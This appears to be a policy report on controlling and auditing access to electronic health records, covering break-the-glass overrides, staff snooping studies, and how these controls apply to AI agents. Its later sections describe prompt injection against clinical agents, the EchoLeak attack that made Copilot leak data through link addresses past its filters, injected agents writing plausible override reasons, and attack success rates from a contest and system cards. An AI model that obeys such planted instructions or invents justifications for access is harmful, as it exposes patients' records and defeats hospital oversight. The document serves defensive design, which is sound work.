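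Norway's auditor general, Riksrevisjonen, found similar problems when it tested the EHRs of four large hospital trusts in spring 2014 for *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*. All four accepted any word or character as a reason for an override. None of the trusts systematically checked its logs on its own initiative, and the auditors thought it was almost a matter of chance whether a trust would discover snooping. At the University Hospital of North Norway, one person's override also opened the chart to other staff for 24 hours, even across the divide between psychiatric and physical care.

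Software can narrow down what reviewers have to read. Stark, Gewald and colleagues (2018), in *Misuse of ‘Break-the-Glass’ Policies in Hospitals*, sorted more than 60,000 accesses at a university medical centre into plausible and questionable ones, so the centre's data protection officer could examine the questionable ones instead of random samples.

### Emergency access in Australia

My Health Record is Australia's national summary of patients' health information. Patients can restrict access with a code, and health workers can override the restriction when there is a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety. Each override automatically notifies the Australian Digital Health Agency, which runs the system.

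Government News, reporting on a national audit, gave figures of 80 overrides in July 2018 and 205 in March 2019. There were 6,557 in 2022, averaging nearly 550 a month, according to *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system*, a 2024 assessment by the OAIC, the national privacy regulator. Few records have a restriction to override. The Australian Digital Health Agency's *My Health Record June 2026 statistics* (2026) lists just over 71,000 people with advanced access controls, and the system already held more than 23 million records two years earlier.

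The OAIC surveyed 300 general practices and pharmacies, all of which had used emergency access in 2022 according to the agency's log. Of the 222 that answered a question about whether they had used it, 145 (65%) said they had not. Fewer than 13% of respondents reviewed their access logs. Some used emergency access when the patient had consented, which can be lawful but isn't what it is for. The OAIC told respondents that they couldn't use it when a patient had forgotten the code, or to check a job applicant's vaccination status.

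The notices don't solve the problem of review. The national audit office, ANAO, had found that the agency couldn't be sure that every emergency access respected patients' privacy. A central agency knows that an override happened but not whether the patient was in danger. The practice can more easily find out, but most of those surveyed seemed unaware that anyone there had used the function.

### Unpredictable care or badly drawn roles

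One explanation for these overrides is that narrow access doesn't fit medical care. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), describes care as often unpredictable and hard to map to strict rules. Patients change wards, diagnoses change, and colleagues ask each other for advice. Hystad cites a survey of 395 doctors, secretaries and radiographers in which 26.5% reported that missing access rights had prevented them from carrying out tasks. On this view, restricting access leads to frequent overrides, and a hospital with fewer restrictions would lose little.

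The other explanation is that the hospitals drew the roles badly, and the logs fit this better. Doctors predictably read the results of tests they ordered. If the law allowed it, a single rule at São João letting whoever orders a genetic test open the report might have prevented hundreds of overrides. A user who gives the same reason for years probably has a regular task that the rules left out. Much of the overriding at Sørlandet was for administrative work that a hospital can plan for, such as quality checks and sending documents to insurers and public bodies.

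The strongest evidence against this is that Sørlandet had already tied access to care decisions and still had hundreds of overrides a day. But the hospital had used the new system for less than a year, and the users Hystad surveyed ranked the shortage of suitable automatic rules as their biggest difficulty, although they agreed only weakly on the order. There were probably more real surprises than the 180 emergency overrides, since staff had no reason to use the emergency function when the everyday one would do. Even so, it seems likely that most overrides came from foreseeable work. Røstad concluded that access should follow care processes more closely, not that hospitals should stop restricting it.

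Likewise, if a scheduling agent keeps getting the same refusal, its designers have probably forgotten a rule and should add it rather than give the agent a way around the refusal.

### When the user is an agent

To the extent that break-the-glass works, it does so because users worry about the consequences for themselves. Users at Sørlandet reported that overriding made them feel mistrusted and watched, as though they were doing something illegal. In the survey of 395 staff, 5.1% had at least once avoided reading information they should have read because the log would show that they had opened it. If logging deters some staff from legitimate access, it presumably deters some from snooping too.

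If an injected instruction has led an agent to open a restricted chart, the warning is more text for the model to process, and the request for a reason is a field to fill in. At the four Norwegian trusts, a full stop would have been enough as a reason. A language model can write a specific, clinically sensible reason in a second and word it differently every time. Even 124 of these reasons would look like good record keeping to a reviewer who might have noticed 124 copies of the same sentence.

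The stated reason is therefore useful only if it comes from a person who can answer for it, through a channel that the attacker can't write to. A clinician should request the override on an EHR screen that the agent can't operate and confirm it with her own password or card, as some hospitals already require for ordinary overrides. Letting the agent ask and the clinician approve would be much weaker, because the attacker could choose the chart and supply the argument for opening it. People who pick reasons from a menu without thinking would probably approve an agent's requests the same way.

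The override should cover one named patient, so that an attacker who takes over the agent afterwards gains access to only one restricted chart. São João's override was narrower still and opened a single report. The clinician should look up the patient herself, because a name or record number suggested by the agent might come from the injected text.

An agent's access should also expire when its task ends. At Sørlandet, an everyday override lasted a day by default, and some users wanted longer. That is reasonable for a nurse who may need to return to the chart, but an agent can read a chart in seconds and doesn't need the remaining hours, which an attacker might use.

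Inherited access makes this worse. If the agent works under a clinician's login, her override may also open the chart to the agent, without anyone deciding that it should. With the settings the auditors found in North Norway, a colleague's override could have opened it too. The EHR has to keep the agent's overrides separate from staff overrides.

Finally, someone who knows the patient's care should review every override, using a list of what the agent read and sent during it. Normen already requires hospitals to document the justification for emergency access and to follow up each use as a nonconformity, or departure from normal procedure. At Sørlandet, this would have meant about three reviews a day for emergency overrides, which a hospital can manage, but 550 a day if everyday overrides were included. An agent's overrides need to be closer to three a day for a hospital to review them all.

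Norway's code comes closest to these conditions because it requires a justification, an end to access, and follow-up, but it was written for human users. The condition that the request come from outside the conversation follows from how prompt injection works and has no real equivalent in rules for staff.

Many agents don't need an override. One that books visits or drafts portal replies can stop and pass the task to a person, which delays it by a few minutes. The case for an override is stronger in an emergency department, where an unconscious patient may arrive with a long restricted chart that the doctor has no time to read. She could break the glass for herself and then separately allow the agent to summarise the chart. If the chart contains an injected instruction, the agent might still send the summary to the wrong person, so the hospital would also have to restrict where the agent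 can send data while the override lasts.

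## Three American studies of access audits and staff snooping

US hospitals that leave charts open to most of their staff rely on the access log to find snoopers afterwards. Three studies tested how many accesses a computer can account for, how well the usual audit rules identify suspicious ones, and whether a warning stops someone from snooping again. The researchers studied people. Hospitals will probably try to audit AI agents the same way, but only some of the methods suit agents.

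### Whose charts staff open

Staff mostly snoop on people they know or have heard of. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes how the North Carolina hospital system's software combines personnel data with EHR activity and raises an alert when an employee seems to have opened the chart of a co-worker, relative, neighbour or VIP. The privacy office follows up every alert, sometimes with the employee's supervisor, and takes no further action if there was a work reason. Vanderbilt University's medical centre (VUMC) in Tennessee warns staff that they can lose their jobs for looking up colleagues, celebrities or people in the news.

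Regulators occasionally act on staff snooping. HHS announced a $240,000 settlement with Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State in *Snooping in Medical Records by Hospital Security Guards*. According to Thomson Reuters' *HHS Investigation of Snooping Security Guards Results in $240,000 Settlement*, the 2023 agreement followed a report that 23 emergency department security guards had used their own logins to open 419 patients' records. Guards seldom need to read medical records, so narrower access permissions would probably have prevented most of this.

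*Detecting and Investigating Unauthorized Access to Electronic Health Records*, a case study from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, describes a Florida clerk who registered emergency patients for a hospital group with 22 locations. He sold details of people hurt in car accidents to the manager of two chiropractic clinics, whose staff then called the patients to offer treatment and lawyers. From late 2009 to July 2011, someone using the clerk's login viewed summary information on more than 763,000 patients, while others in his job normally accessed 12,100. He used a screen that listed ten patients at a time, spent less than a second on most screens, and stopped when he saw an accident.

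The log recorded all of this, but nobody reviewed it. In July 2011 the hospital fired the clerk for opening the record of a doctor who had died in a shooting in one of its parking garages, but didn't check what else he had opened. The clinic manager then recruited the clerk's wife, who also worked at the hospital. The scheme came to light a month later, when a nurse at the hospital complained that a stranger had phoned about her daughter's accident. Because employees shared passwords and could log in at several terminals at once, the hospital had to match the log against payroll records to show that the clerk had been at work when the records were opened. The clerk went to prison for a year and a day, and the manager for four years.

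CMS describes patient complaints as the most common way such cases are discovered. It also cites a 2013 Minnesota survey in which only about 34% of hospitals and 57% of clinics monitored unauthorised access in response to alerts from their EHRs.

### How common snooping is

The most familiar figure is that unauthorised access by employees causes about a quarter of PHI breaches. It comes from a study by John Jiang and Ge Bai in *JAMA Internal Medicine* of nearly 1,150 breaches between October 2009 and December 2017. The study's category is much broader than snooping. Jiang explained in MSUToday's *Health care providers* (2018) that it covers unauthorised access "or disclosure", which includes employees who email data to the wrong person, send it unencrypted or take it home.

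Figures like this come from HHS's public list, which covers breaches affecting 500 or more people. The list omits smaller cases, such as a nurse opening her ex-husband's chart or the Yakima guards snooping in 419 records. The quarter is therefore weak evidence of how often staff snoop, which nobody seems to have measured well.

It also describes a period that has ended. Ignatovski (2026), in *Business Associates’ Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches*, counted 6,612 large breaches up to the end of 2025, with unauthorised access or disclosure accounting for 22.4% of them. Hacking and other IT incidents rose from 4% of the breaches in 2010 to 81% in 2024. The smaller share for other causes does not necessarily mean that staff have become more honest, because the number of hacking reports grew enormously.

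### Explaining an access from the database

An access log can show a patient which doctor opened her chart, but not why. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) tried to supply the reason automatically. They used a week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System, covering about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the charts of 124,000 patients. Each entry held a time, user, patient and action code. At the time, hospitals mostly examined logs after a complaint or monitored the charts of famous patients such as Britney Spears, whose record hospital employees had improperly opened in 2008.

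Fabbri and LeFevre's main idea is that the hospital's database usually already contains the reason for a legitimate access. In their example, Dr. Dave has opened Alice's chart. A program can look for the reason like this:

1. It takes the patient from the log entry, Alice.
2. It finds Alice in the table of appointments.
3. It reads off the doctor she had the appointment with, Dr. Dave.
4. It compares him with the user in the log entry. They match, so the explanation is that Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave.

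Dr. Dave has also opened the chart of Bob, whose appointment was with Dr. Mike. The path here is longer, running from Bob to his appointment, to Dr. Mike, to Dr. Mike's department, Pediatrics, and finally to Dr. Dave, who also works in Pediatrics. A path counts as an explanation only if it connects the patient to the particular user who opened the chart. If the program finds only that Alice had an appointment with someone else, it has not explained why Dr. Dave opened her chart.

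The general form of a path, such as "the patient had an appointment with the user", is a template, and one template can explain thousands of accesses. Fabbri and LeFevre also wrote a program that finds templates automatically. It starts from the patient and adds one link at a time, dropping any path that fits fewer than 1% of accesses. This is safe because adding a link never makes a path fit more accesses. An administrator then reviews the remaining templates.

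Nurses were a problem, because an appointment usually names only the doctor. Department codes didn't help much, since the hospital gave doctors and nurses who worked together different codes. Fabbri and LeFevre therefore inferred teams from the log itself, on the assumption that people who work together open the same charts. The strength of the link between two users is

W = Σ 1/n²

where the sum runs over the patients whose charts both of them opened, and n is the number of users who opened that patient's chart. If two people share one chart that three users opened and another that only they opened, their link is 1/9 + 1/4, or about 0.36. A chart that half the hospital has opened adds almost nothing. A clustering program then sorted the users into 33 top-level groups. One was clearly the cancer centre. Another was psychiatric care, and it included the medical students who were training there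 that week, whom a role called "medical student" would have lumped together with all the others.

### What the 94% consists of

With these groups, which they learned from the first six days of the log, Fabbri and LeFevre could explain over 94% of accesses on the seventh. If that day was typical, about 270,000 accesses a week would remain unexplained. At one minute each, reviewing them would take 4,500 hours a week, the full-time work of more than 110 people.

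The 94% also relies heavily on a weak template, which explains an access if the user had opened the chart before. The log contained about 500,000 distinct user-patient pairs, so roughly 4 million of the 4.5 million accesses, or 89%, were repeats. Before adding the groups, Fabbri and LeFevre used this template together with three better ones, which linked the patient to the user through an appointment, a visit or a document. The four explained 90% of accesses, so the three better templates can have added only about one percentage point. They explained about 11% of first accesses.

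Many repeat accesses are surely innocent, and some are probably just a doctor clicking from the laboratory results to a letter. But an improper first access cannot justify the next one. If a previous access counts as an explanation, someone who snoops on a neighbour's record on Monday has an explanation for opening it again on Tuesday. An auditor can avoid this problem by looking only at first accesses, which Fabbri and LeFevre considered the harder and more interesting test.

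The method does less well on that test but is still useful. Once the researchers added data on laboratory tests, medications and X-rays, direct links such as an appointment explained about 34% of first accesses on the seventh day. Longer paths that used the inferred groups explained 73%. Some of the rest were unexplained only because the researchers' data was incomplete. For instance, it had no appointments from outside the study period. The departments with the most unexplained accesses included anaesthesia, health information management, and the nurses who help with intravenous lines throughout the hospital. Staff in these departments work with everyone, so they don't fit into any one team.

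Longer paths also explain accesses that they shouldn't. Fabbri and LeFevre tested this by mixing the real log with an equally long fake one that paired users and patients at random. When they used the groups with appointments, visits and documents, more than 90% of the explained accesses were real. Adding the data on tests and drugs lowered this to 66% for groups of the same size.

Random pairs are also easier to catch than real snoopers. Only about 3 in 10,000 possible pairs of user and patient occurred in the real log, so a random pair will seldom have anything in common, whereas snoopers choose people close to them. A cancer nurse who opens the chart of a colleague having chemotherapy on her own ward has a good path to that patient. Fabbri and LeFevre did not test the method on known cases of snooping, so the share of snoopers whose access it would wrongly treat as legitimate is unknown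 and could be large.

### Testing the usual audit rules

Most audit software, including UNC Health's, flags accesses that fit a list of bad reasons instead of looking for good ones. Hedda and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems*, pointed out that these flagging rules seem logical but that hardly anyone had checked whether they work. They examined 8 million accesses from one week in a large EHR system.

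Some flags fired more often than the researchers had expected. This isn't very surprising, since hospital employees and their families often go to the employee's own hospital for treatment, and the doctors and nurses treating them have to open their charts. Hedda and colleagues then checked the flagged accesses against five simple clinical reasons, which explained 16% to 43% of them.

That range is a minimum for the share of false alarms. The other 57% to 84% of flags are not all snooping, because five reasons can't cover everything that staff legitimately do, and the Michigan data show how much legitimate work leaves no obvious trace in the database. A flag on its own is therefore fairly weak evidence against an employee. A hospital can shorten its reviewers' queue by between a sixth and two-fifths with little downside if it lets software dismiss the flags that have a simple explanation,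 though a few real snoopers would escape, such as a nurse who is curious about a cousin on her own ward.

Later work has mostly added more elaborate statistics. In 2014 Menon and colleagues applied collaborative filtering, the technique that online shops use to recommend products, to find accesses that don't fit the pattern of similar users. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that this study used old data from a single site and left out details such as the time of day. It says the early research generally relied on logs with little context, focused on single providers and lacked validated measures of success. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* adds that researchers rarely test their methods on real audit logs. Hospitals still have little independent evidence to help them choose audit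 software.

### A warning by email

Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, tested how snoopers respond when they learn that the hospital has noticed. Between January and July 2018, the monitoring system at a large academic medical centre flagged 444 employees for opening, without permission, the charts of patients they were not treating. On the night of the access, the hospital emailed 219 of them to say that it had identified them as having opened a patient's record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access is a privacy violation. The other 225 got no email. The hospital disciplined all 444 employees, but only after the trial.

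| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who snooped again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat accesses | 4 | 326 |
| Repeat accesses to the same patient's chart | 4 | 313 |
| Repeat accesses to another patient's chart | 0 | 13 |

The difference is far too large to be chance. It also lasted for a while, since the four warned employees who snooped again did so 20 to 70 days after the first time. In contrast, 27% of repeat accesses by unwarned employees came within ten days.

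The same-patient figures show that these employees kept returning to one person's chart, perhaps a relative's or an ex-partner's. The trial is therefore good evidence that a warning stops people from going back to a chart, but much weaker evidence that it stops them from choosing someone new. Only 13 of the accesses made without a warning were to a new patient's chart, and two or three people could have made them all. The Michigan template for repeat accesses would also have explained all 313 return visits, as long as the log went back to the first visit.

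Jiang and colleagues call the trial nonrandomized and followed a reporting guideline for such studies, yet they write that the employees who got the email were "randomly selected". If someone chose whom to warn, the two groups may have differed from the start, and the paper does not compare their jobs or seniority. The description of the statistics also contains a sentence about hospitals' unreimbursed Medicaid costs, which evidently belongs to another study. Culbertson worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records, so he had a commercial interest in the result.

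Jiang and colleagues also report that later checks confirmed every flagged access as a real breach. This is hard to reconcile with the many false alarms that Hedda and colleagues found, unless the hospital had already removed innocent people from the group of 444. No replication seems to have appeared since 2022. Still, the effect is so large that some of it would probably remain after correcting for substantial bias, and a same-night email costs a hospital almost nothing once it has the monitoring.

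It is less clear why the email worked, because it both reminded employees of a rule and told them that the hospital was watching. A survey by Kuo, Talley and Cheng (2019), *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, suggests that the threat of being caught matters. Among 303 employees of a large Taiwanese hospital, those who thought punishment was severe or certain were more inclined to say they would obey the privacy policy. The survey used a convenience sample and measured intentions rather than behavior. Both explanations assume a reader who can remember a rule when tempted or fear being caught.

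### What carries over to agents

Deterrence does not carry over to a manipulated agent, for the same reason that a break-the-glass warning wouldn't stop one. If the agent works under a nurse's login, she might get the email, and she could truthfully reply only that she hadn't opened the chart.

Hospitals can still copy the speed of the medical centre, which reacted on the night of the access. With an agent, waiting until night would be too slow, so the useful response is for software to suspend the agent's credentials at once and pass its work to staff until someone has read the log.

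Some methods of detecting staff snooping also work for AI agents, but the rules about relatives, neighbours and co-workers don't, because an agent has none of these and no personnel file to compare with the charts it opens. It is worse if the agent uses a nurse's login, because the software would check the agent's reads against her family and address, and would raise an alert about her whenever the agent answered a message from someone who lives on her street.

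Checks on volume are more promising. Human snooping is usually narrow and slow, as with the Yakima guards and the employees who returned to one chart, whereas an agent can open charts as fast as the EHR delivers them. The Florida clerk is an exception, since he listed 763,000 patients over more than a year and a half. At ten patients per screen, that takes at least 76,300 screens, or about 21 hours at one second each. He could do this because the EHR let him list patients at hospitals where he didn't work.

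The clerk also viewed about 63 times as many patients as his colleagues, and nobody noticed because the hospital never compared the numbers. For many agents, a hospital can set a much tighter limit than it could for a clerk. An agent that drafts replies to portal messages should normally open one patient's chart per message, so software can raise an alarm if it opens a second. A scheduling agent has to look at many patients' appointments, so its limit would be looser and would have to cover both the number of patients and the kinds of data it reads.

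An attacker who wants only a few records can stay under such limits, and explanation-based auditing may miss him too. Suppose an injected message makes the reply agent, working under a cardiology nurse's login, open the charts of patients who have cardiology appointments that afternoon. Each patient has an appointment with one of the nurse's colleagues, so each read has a path and looks explained. If the agent instead went through the whole patient list alphabetically, most of the reads would resemble the random pairs in the fake log and have no path, so the Michigan method would probably catch that attack more easily.

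The template for repeat accesses and the inferred teams would both cause trouble with agents. An agent that has worked at a hospital for a year will have opened a large share of the charts already, so the template would explain almost anything it did. Auditors should drop that template for agents, or at least apply it only within a single task. An agent that serves every department also belongs to no team, like the nurses who help with intravenous lines. It would regularly produce legitimate but unexplained reads, and reviewers would soon learn to ignore them. Auditors could explain these reads easily if they knew which clinician the agent was working for each time.

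### What an agent's log entry must add

An ordinary access log shows the user, the time, the chart, where the user logged in from and whether they printed anything, according to *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*. US certification rules, set out in *Auditable events and tamper-resistance* (2020), require EHR software to record actions on electronic health information and whether the log itself is switched on. Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise, an organisation that promotes common technical standards, has a profile for audit trails. According to *eHealth Cloud Security Challenges*, an administrator can use the profile to see which patients' records a user opened, which users opened a given patient's record, and which logins failed.

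For staff this is a tolerable minimum, because a reviewer who wants to know more can ask the employee. An agent's answer would be worth no more than the reason it might give for an override, so the log has to contain the context from the start. Besides the agent's own identifier, each entry for a tool call should therefore record:

- *The person the agent acts for.* With this, an auditor can look for a path from the patient to the clinician.
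- *The task.* The entry should identify the particular job, such as "reply to this message from this patient", and not just a general purpose like "treatment".
- *The untrusted text read before the call.* The entry should list every message, letter or scan from outside that the model had received since the task began, with its author if the hospital knows who that was.

Suppose the agent is answering the patient with the blood pressure tablets. A useful log entry would show that the reply agent was working on this patient's message for a named nurse, and that it requested another patient's medication list after reading the message and a scanned letter from March. A simple rule can flag every such request without statistics, because the patient in the request is not the patient in the task. Some of these mismatches will be legitimate, but there should be few enough for people to review them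 all.

If the hospital later discovers that an old letter contained hidden instructions, it can use the list of untrusted text to find the tool calls that agents made after reading that letter, instead of suspecting everything they have read since it arrived. The log shouldn't hold copies of the letters, because copies would create a second store of PHI. A reference to the exact version of each document is enough if the hospital keeps that version.

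The software that carries out the tool calls should write these entries, taking the task and the clinician's name from the EHR when the task starts. If the model filled in the fields, an attacker could get it to name a task that would justify the access. Before deployment, a hospital should check that its own system fills in all these fields, whatever log format it uses, even if that is AuditEvent, the log format in the FHIR standard for exchanging health data.

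An auditor could see from such an entry which texts the model had seen before a read, but still could not tell which one caused it. After a long task, there may be dozens of documents to consider. If a reply tells a parent with proxy access about a teenager's prescription, every entry will look correct, because the agent opened the right chart for the right task. To find that kind of disclosure, the hospital would also have to record what the agent sent and to whom.

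## EchoLeak and assistants that inherit their user's access

An outsider doesn't need a login to get data from an agent that already works under someone else's. The clearest example so far is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs. Aim Security, a start-up that sells protection for AI systems, named the flaw and disclosed it in June 2025. Anyone who could email an employee could have used it to obtain data that the employee was allowed to read.

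### What one email could reach

Copilot answers questions by searching its user's material, which includes emails, Teams chats, OneDrive files and documents on a company's internal SharePoint sites, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. The attacker needed only an email containing instructions for Copilot, without an account or malicious software.

Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, called EchoLeak the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, because the victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the attack began only when the user later asked Copilot about a subject that the email mentioned. Copilot then found the email in its search and followed the instructions in it.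 An agent that answers portal messages would not need a question from its user, because it reads outsiders' messages as part of its normal operation.

EchoLeak sent data out through a web address. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes it as an extended form of an attack already seen in a dozen products, in which the model writes private data into the address of a link and the data reaches the attacker's server when someone follows it. Aim's version didn't need anyone to follow the link, and it got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions, filters on links and images, and restriction on where the program could send requests.

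Accounts differ on how much an attacker could have taken. Aim refers to the most sensitive data in the model's current context, meaning the text available to the model during a conversation, and SecurityWeek mentions information from the user's earlier chats. Goldman describes Copilot searching internal files. In any case, an attacker could have taken only data the user could access.

Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that his team had spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot and reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May and finished by June. It made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports a critical severity score of 9.3 and Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw. Researchers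 demonstrated the vulnerability, but no theft of real data is known. Microsoft is well placed to know whether anyone exploited it, although victims could hardly have alerted it, since Gruss said that Copilot would hide where its instructions had come from.

For five months, Copilot had a serious flaw that its customers didn't know about and couldn't have fixed. But they controlled how much data their employees, and therefore their employees' assistants, could read.

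### Why the permission check didn't help

Copilot's permissions may have worked as designed during EchoLeak, although TechRepublic says the attack circumvented Copilot's strict permission models. When Copilot looks for a file, the system checks whether the user may read it. A search in an EchoLeak attack would have passed this check because the user was a real employee with a legitimate account. The check didn't cover who had written the instructions behind the search or who would receive the result.

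The general fault in inherited access is that an attacker who has no access can use the user's through the assistant. Aim's researchers objected that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data at all. Gruss attributed the fault to agents handling trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process", and thought a lasting fix would require either redesigning agents or putting mandatory controls around them.

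Willison calls the combination that makes such thefts possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. The agent answering the patient with the blood pressure tablets has all three if it works under a nurse's login and sends its own replies. The hospital can't remove the exposure to malicious text, because the agent exists to read what patients write. It can reduce the agent's access to private data by narrowing its credentials, and its ability to send data out by closing outward channels.

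Memory can extend the problem when several staff members share an agent that keeps notes between tasks. One patient's data could turn up in work on another patient, and an instruction planted in one nurse's session could take effect in a colleague's. Patient data in the agent's memory therefore needs access limits as strict as those on the original charts.

### The case for inherited access

Inherited access has real advantages. A software maker could argue that a hospital has already spent years deciding what its nurses may see, and that if the assistant follows those decisions, nobody has to write and maintain a second set of permissions, which would contain its own mistakes. Even one set can be hard to maintain, as it was for the Portuguese hospital that was fined over its surplus doctor accounts.

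The assistant also has the same access as the clinician, so it never shows a nurse anything she couldn't have opened herself, and it never misses a document she could have found. This matters for safety because a summary that leaves out an allergy because the agent lacked permission to read one letter could be worse than no summary. Finally, the hospital can revoke access in one place. When the nurse resigns, it closes her account and the assistant stops working too.

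Giving an assistant the same access as its user is a good safeguard against a curious nurse using it to see more than she should. It doesn't help against prompt injection, where the attacker is a stranger with no access of his own.

Saving administrative work is a more persuasive reason for inherited access, but the saving is smaller for an agent with one fixed task, because a hospital can list the data it needs in advance. For a general assistant that answers whatever a doctor asks, that list would be long and often wrong. Inherited access makes more sense there, provided that only the doctor sees the answers and the assistant has no other way to send data. An injected instruction could still make the assistant read the wrong chart, but the data would go only to the doctor, who is allowed to see it.

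A delegated identity doesn't have to carry all of the clinician's access, so a hospital buying an agent should find out whether the EHR can limit the agent to the chart the clinician has open, whether the clinician's break-the-glass override extends to the agent, and whether the log separates the agent's reads from the clinician's. A vendor's assurance that the agent "respects existing permissions" doesn't answer these questions, and Copilot was vulnerable to EchoLeak even though it respected its user's permissions.

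### A departed doctor's calendar

In September 2024, an Otter meeting assistant also used a person's access, though without an attacker, to record Ontario hospital doctors discussing seven patients. *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the hospital from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, explains how the assistant gained access.

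The doctor who owned the Otter account had left the hospital in June 2023. Contrary to hospital policy, he had used his personal email address for the invitation to the regular liver rounds, and the organiser never took him off the list, so the invitation stayed in his private calendar for over a year. In September 2024 he installed Otter on his own device. On September 23 it used the calendar link to join the online meeting and recorded it. Scassa points out in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that the AI agent attended rounds the doctor himself hadn't attended since he left.

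The recording included the patients' names, diagnoses, medical notes and treatment. The hospital discovered it only because Otter emailed a summary afterwards, with a link to the transcript. Of the 65 recipients, 53 confirmed they had deleted the email or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital asked the doctor to have Otter delete the recording, but he didn't respond. The commissioner's office thought the hospital should have asked Otter directly.

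This is a problem for the argument that inherited access can be revoked in one place. The doctor's job had ended, but he could still access the meeting through an invitation that no one had thought of as a credential. A person who has changed jobs seldom dials in to his old department's meetings, but an agent can use leftover access like this even if its owner has forgotten about it.

The hospital responded with new training, new policies and a firewall rule that blocks tools such as Otter on its premises. The firewall rule would probably not have prevented this breach, since the doctor no longer worked there. Two of the commissioner's recommendations address the cause more directly. One is an audit of how the hospital removes departing staff, including from calendar invitations. The other is a compulsory waiting room for online meetings about patients, so that an invitation alone is not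 enough to get in and the host must admit each participant.

### How often injection works now

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent public test, a three-week contest run with several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models from late 2025. The models worked as agents in 41 scenarios that involved calling tools, writing code or operating a computer through its screen, and some of the tool scenarios were about health care.

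Each participant in the contest could plant text in one place the agent would read, such as an email. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. The contest is therefore unusually relevant to silent access. The harmful actions also resembled the agent's normal work, as an unnecessary chart search would resemble a clinical agent's.

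Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies.

Unlike an outsider writing to a hospital, the contestants could see the conversation so far, knew exactly which tool call they wanted, and got immediate feedback. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But they didn't test attacks that develop over several exchanges, and a patient can write again after reading the first reply.

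A rate per attempt can look reassuringly small. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At a 0.5% success rate per attempt, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because attacks almost always fail in some situations and succeed quickly in others, so the true figure may be lower. Figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat took from the February 2026 system card (the developer's published report on a model's tests), show how large the difference can be. When the model operated a screen without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 78% by the eighth attempt, but in the tests it took 200 attempts to reach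 that level.

| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 models, late 2025 | Tools, coding and screen use | About 272,000 in total | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen use, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen use, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen use, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
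| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Coding, attacks that adapt to the model | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

The last row comes from the June 2026 system card, as quoted by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), which gives 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8 on the same measure. Anthropic also reported there that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external injection benchmark by Gray Swan, the company that hosted the contest. These rates are already somewhat old because newer models have followed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 appeared in September.

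The setting matters at least as much as the model. The same model withstood every attack while coding but failed in most cases when it worked through a computer screen and the attacker could keep trying. A clinical agent that calls a few well-defined tools is closer to the contest's tool scenarios than to either of Anthropic's settings. If the EHR offers no suitable interface, however, a hospital might have its agent click through the ordinary screens, which looks riskier. None of these percentages can be carried over to a particular hospital, but they do support planning for an occasional successful attack, especially since anyone with a portal account can send more than one message.

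### Medical questions with planted instructions

The medical benchmark *MPIB* compares instructions injected into the user's question with instructions injected into a document that the model retrieves. Only 1,226 of its 9,697 medical cases contain an injection, and the results come from a test set with 131 injected cases per model in each configuration. The 13 models are openly available and fairly old, and include Llama 3.1 and several models tuned for medicine.

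Without added defences, an injected instruction in the question led to seriously harmful advice in 64% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. When the instruction was in a retrieved document, the rate was lower for every model, ranging from 2% to 64%. Hospital agents would mostly encounter injections in documents such as letters and notes, and the planted documents still led to at least moderately harmful answers in 53% to 92% of cases.

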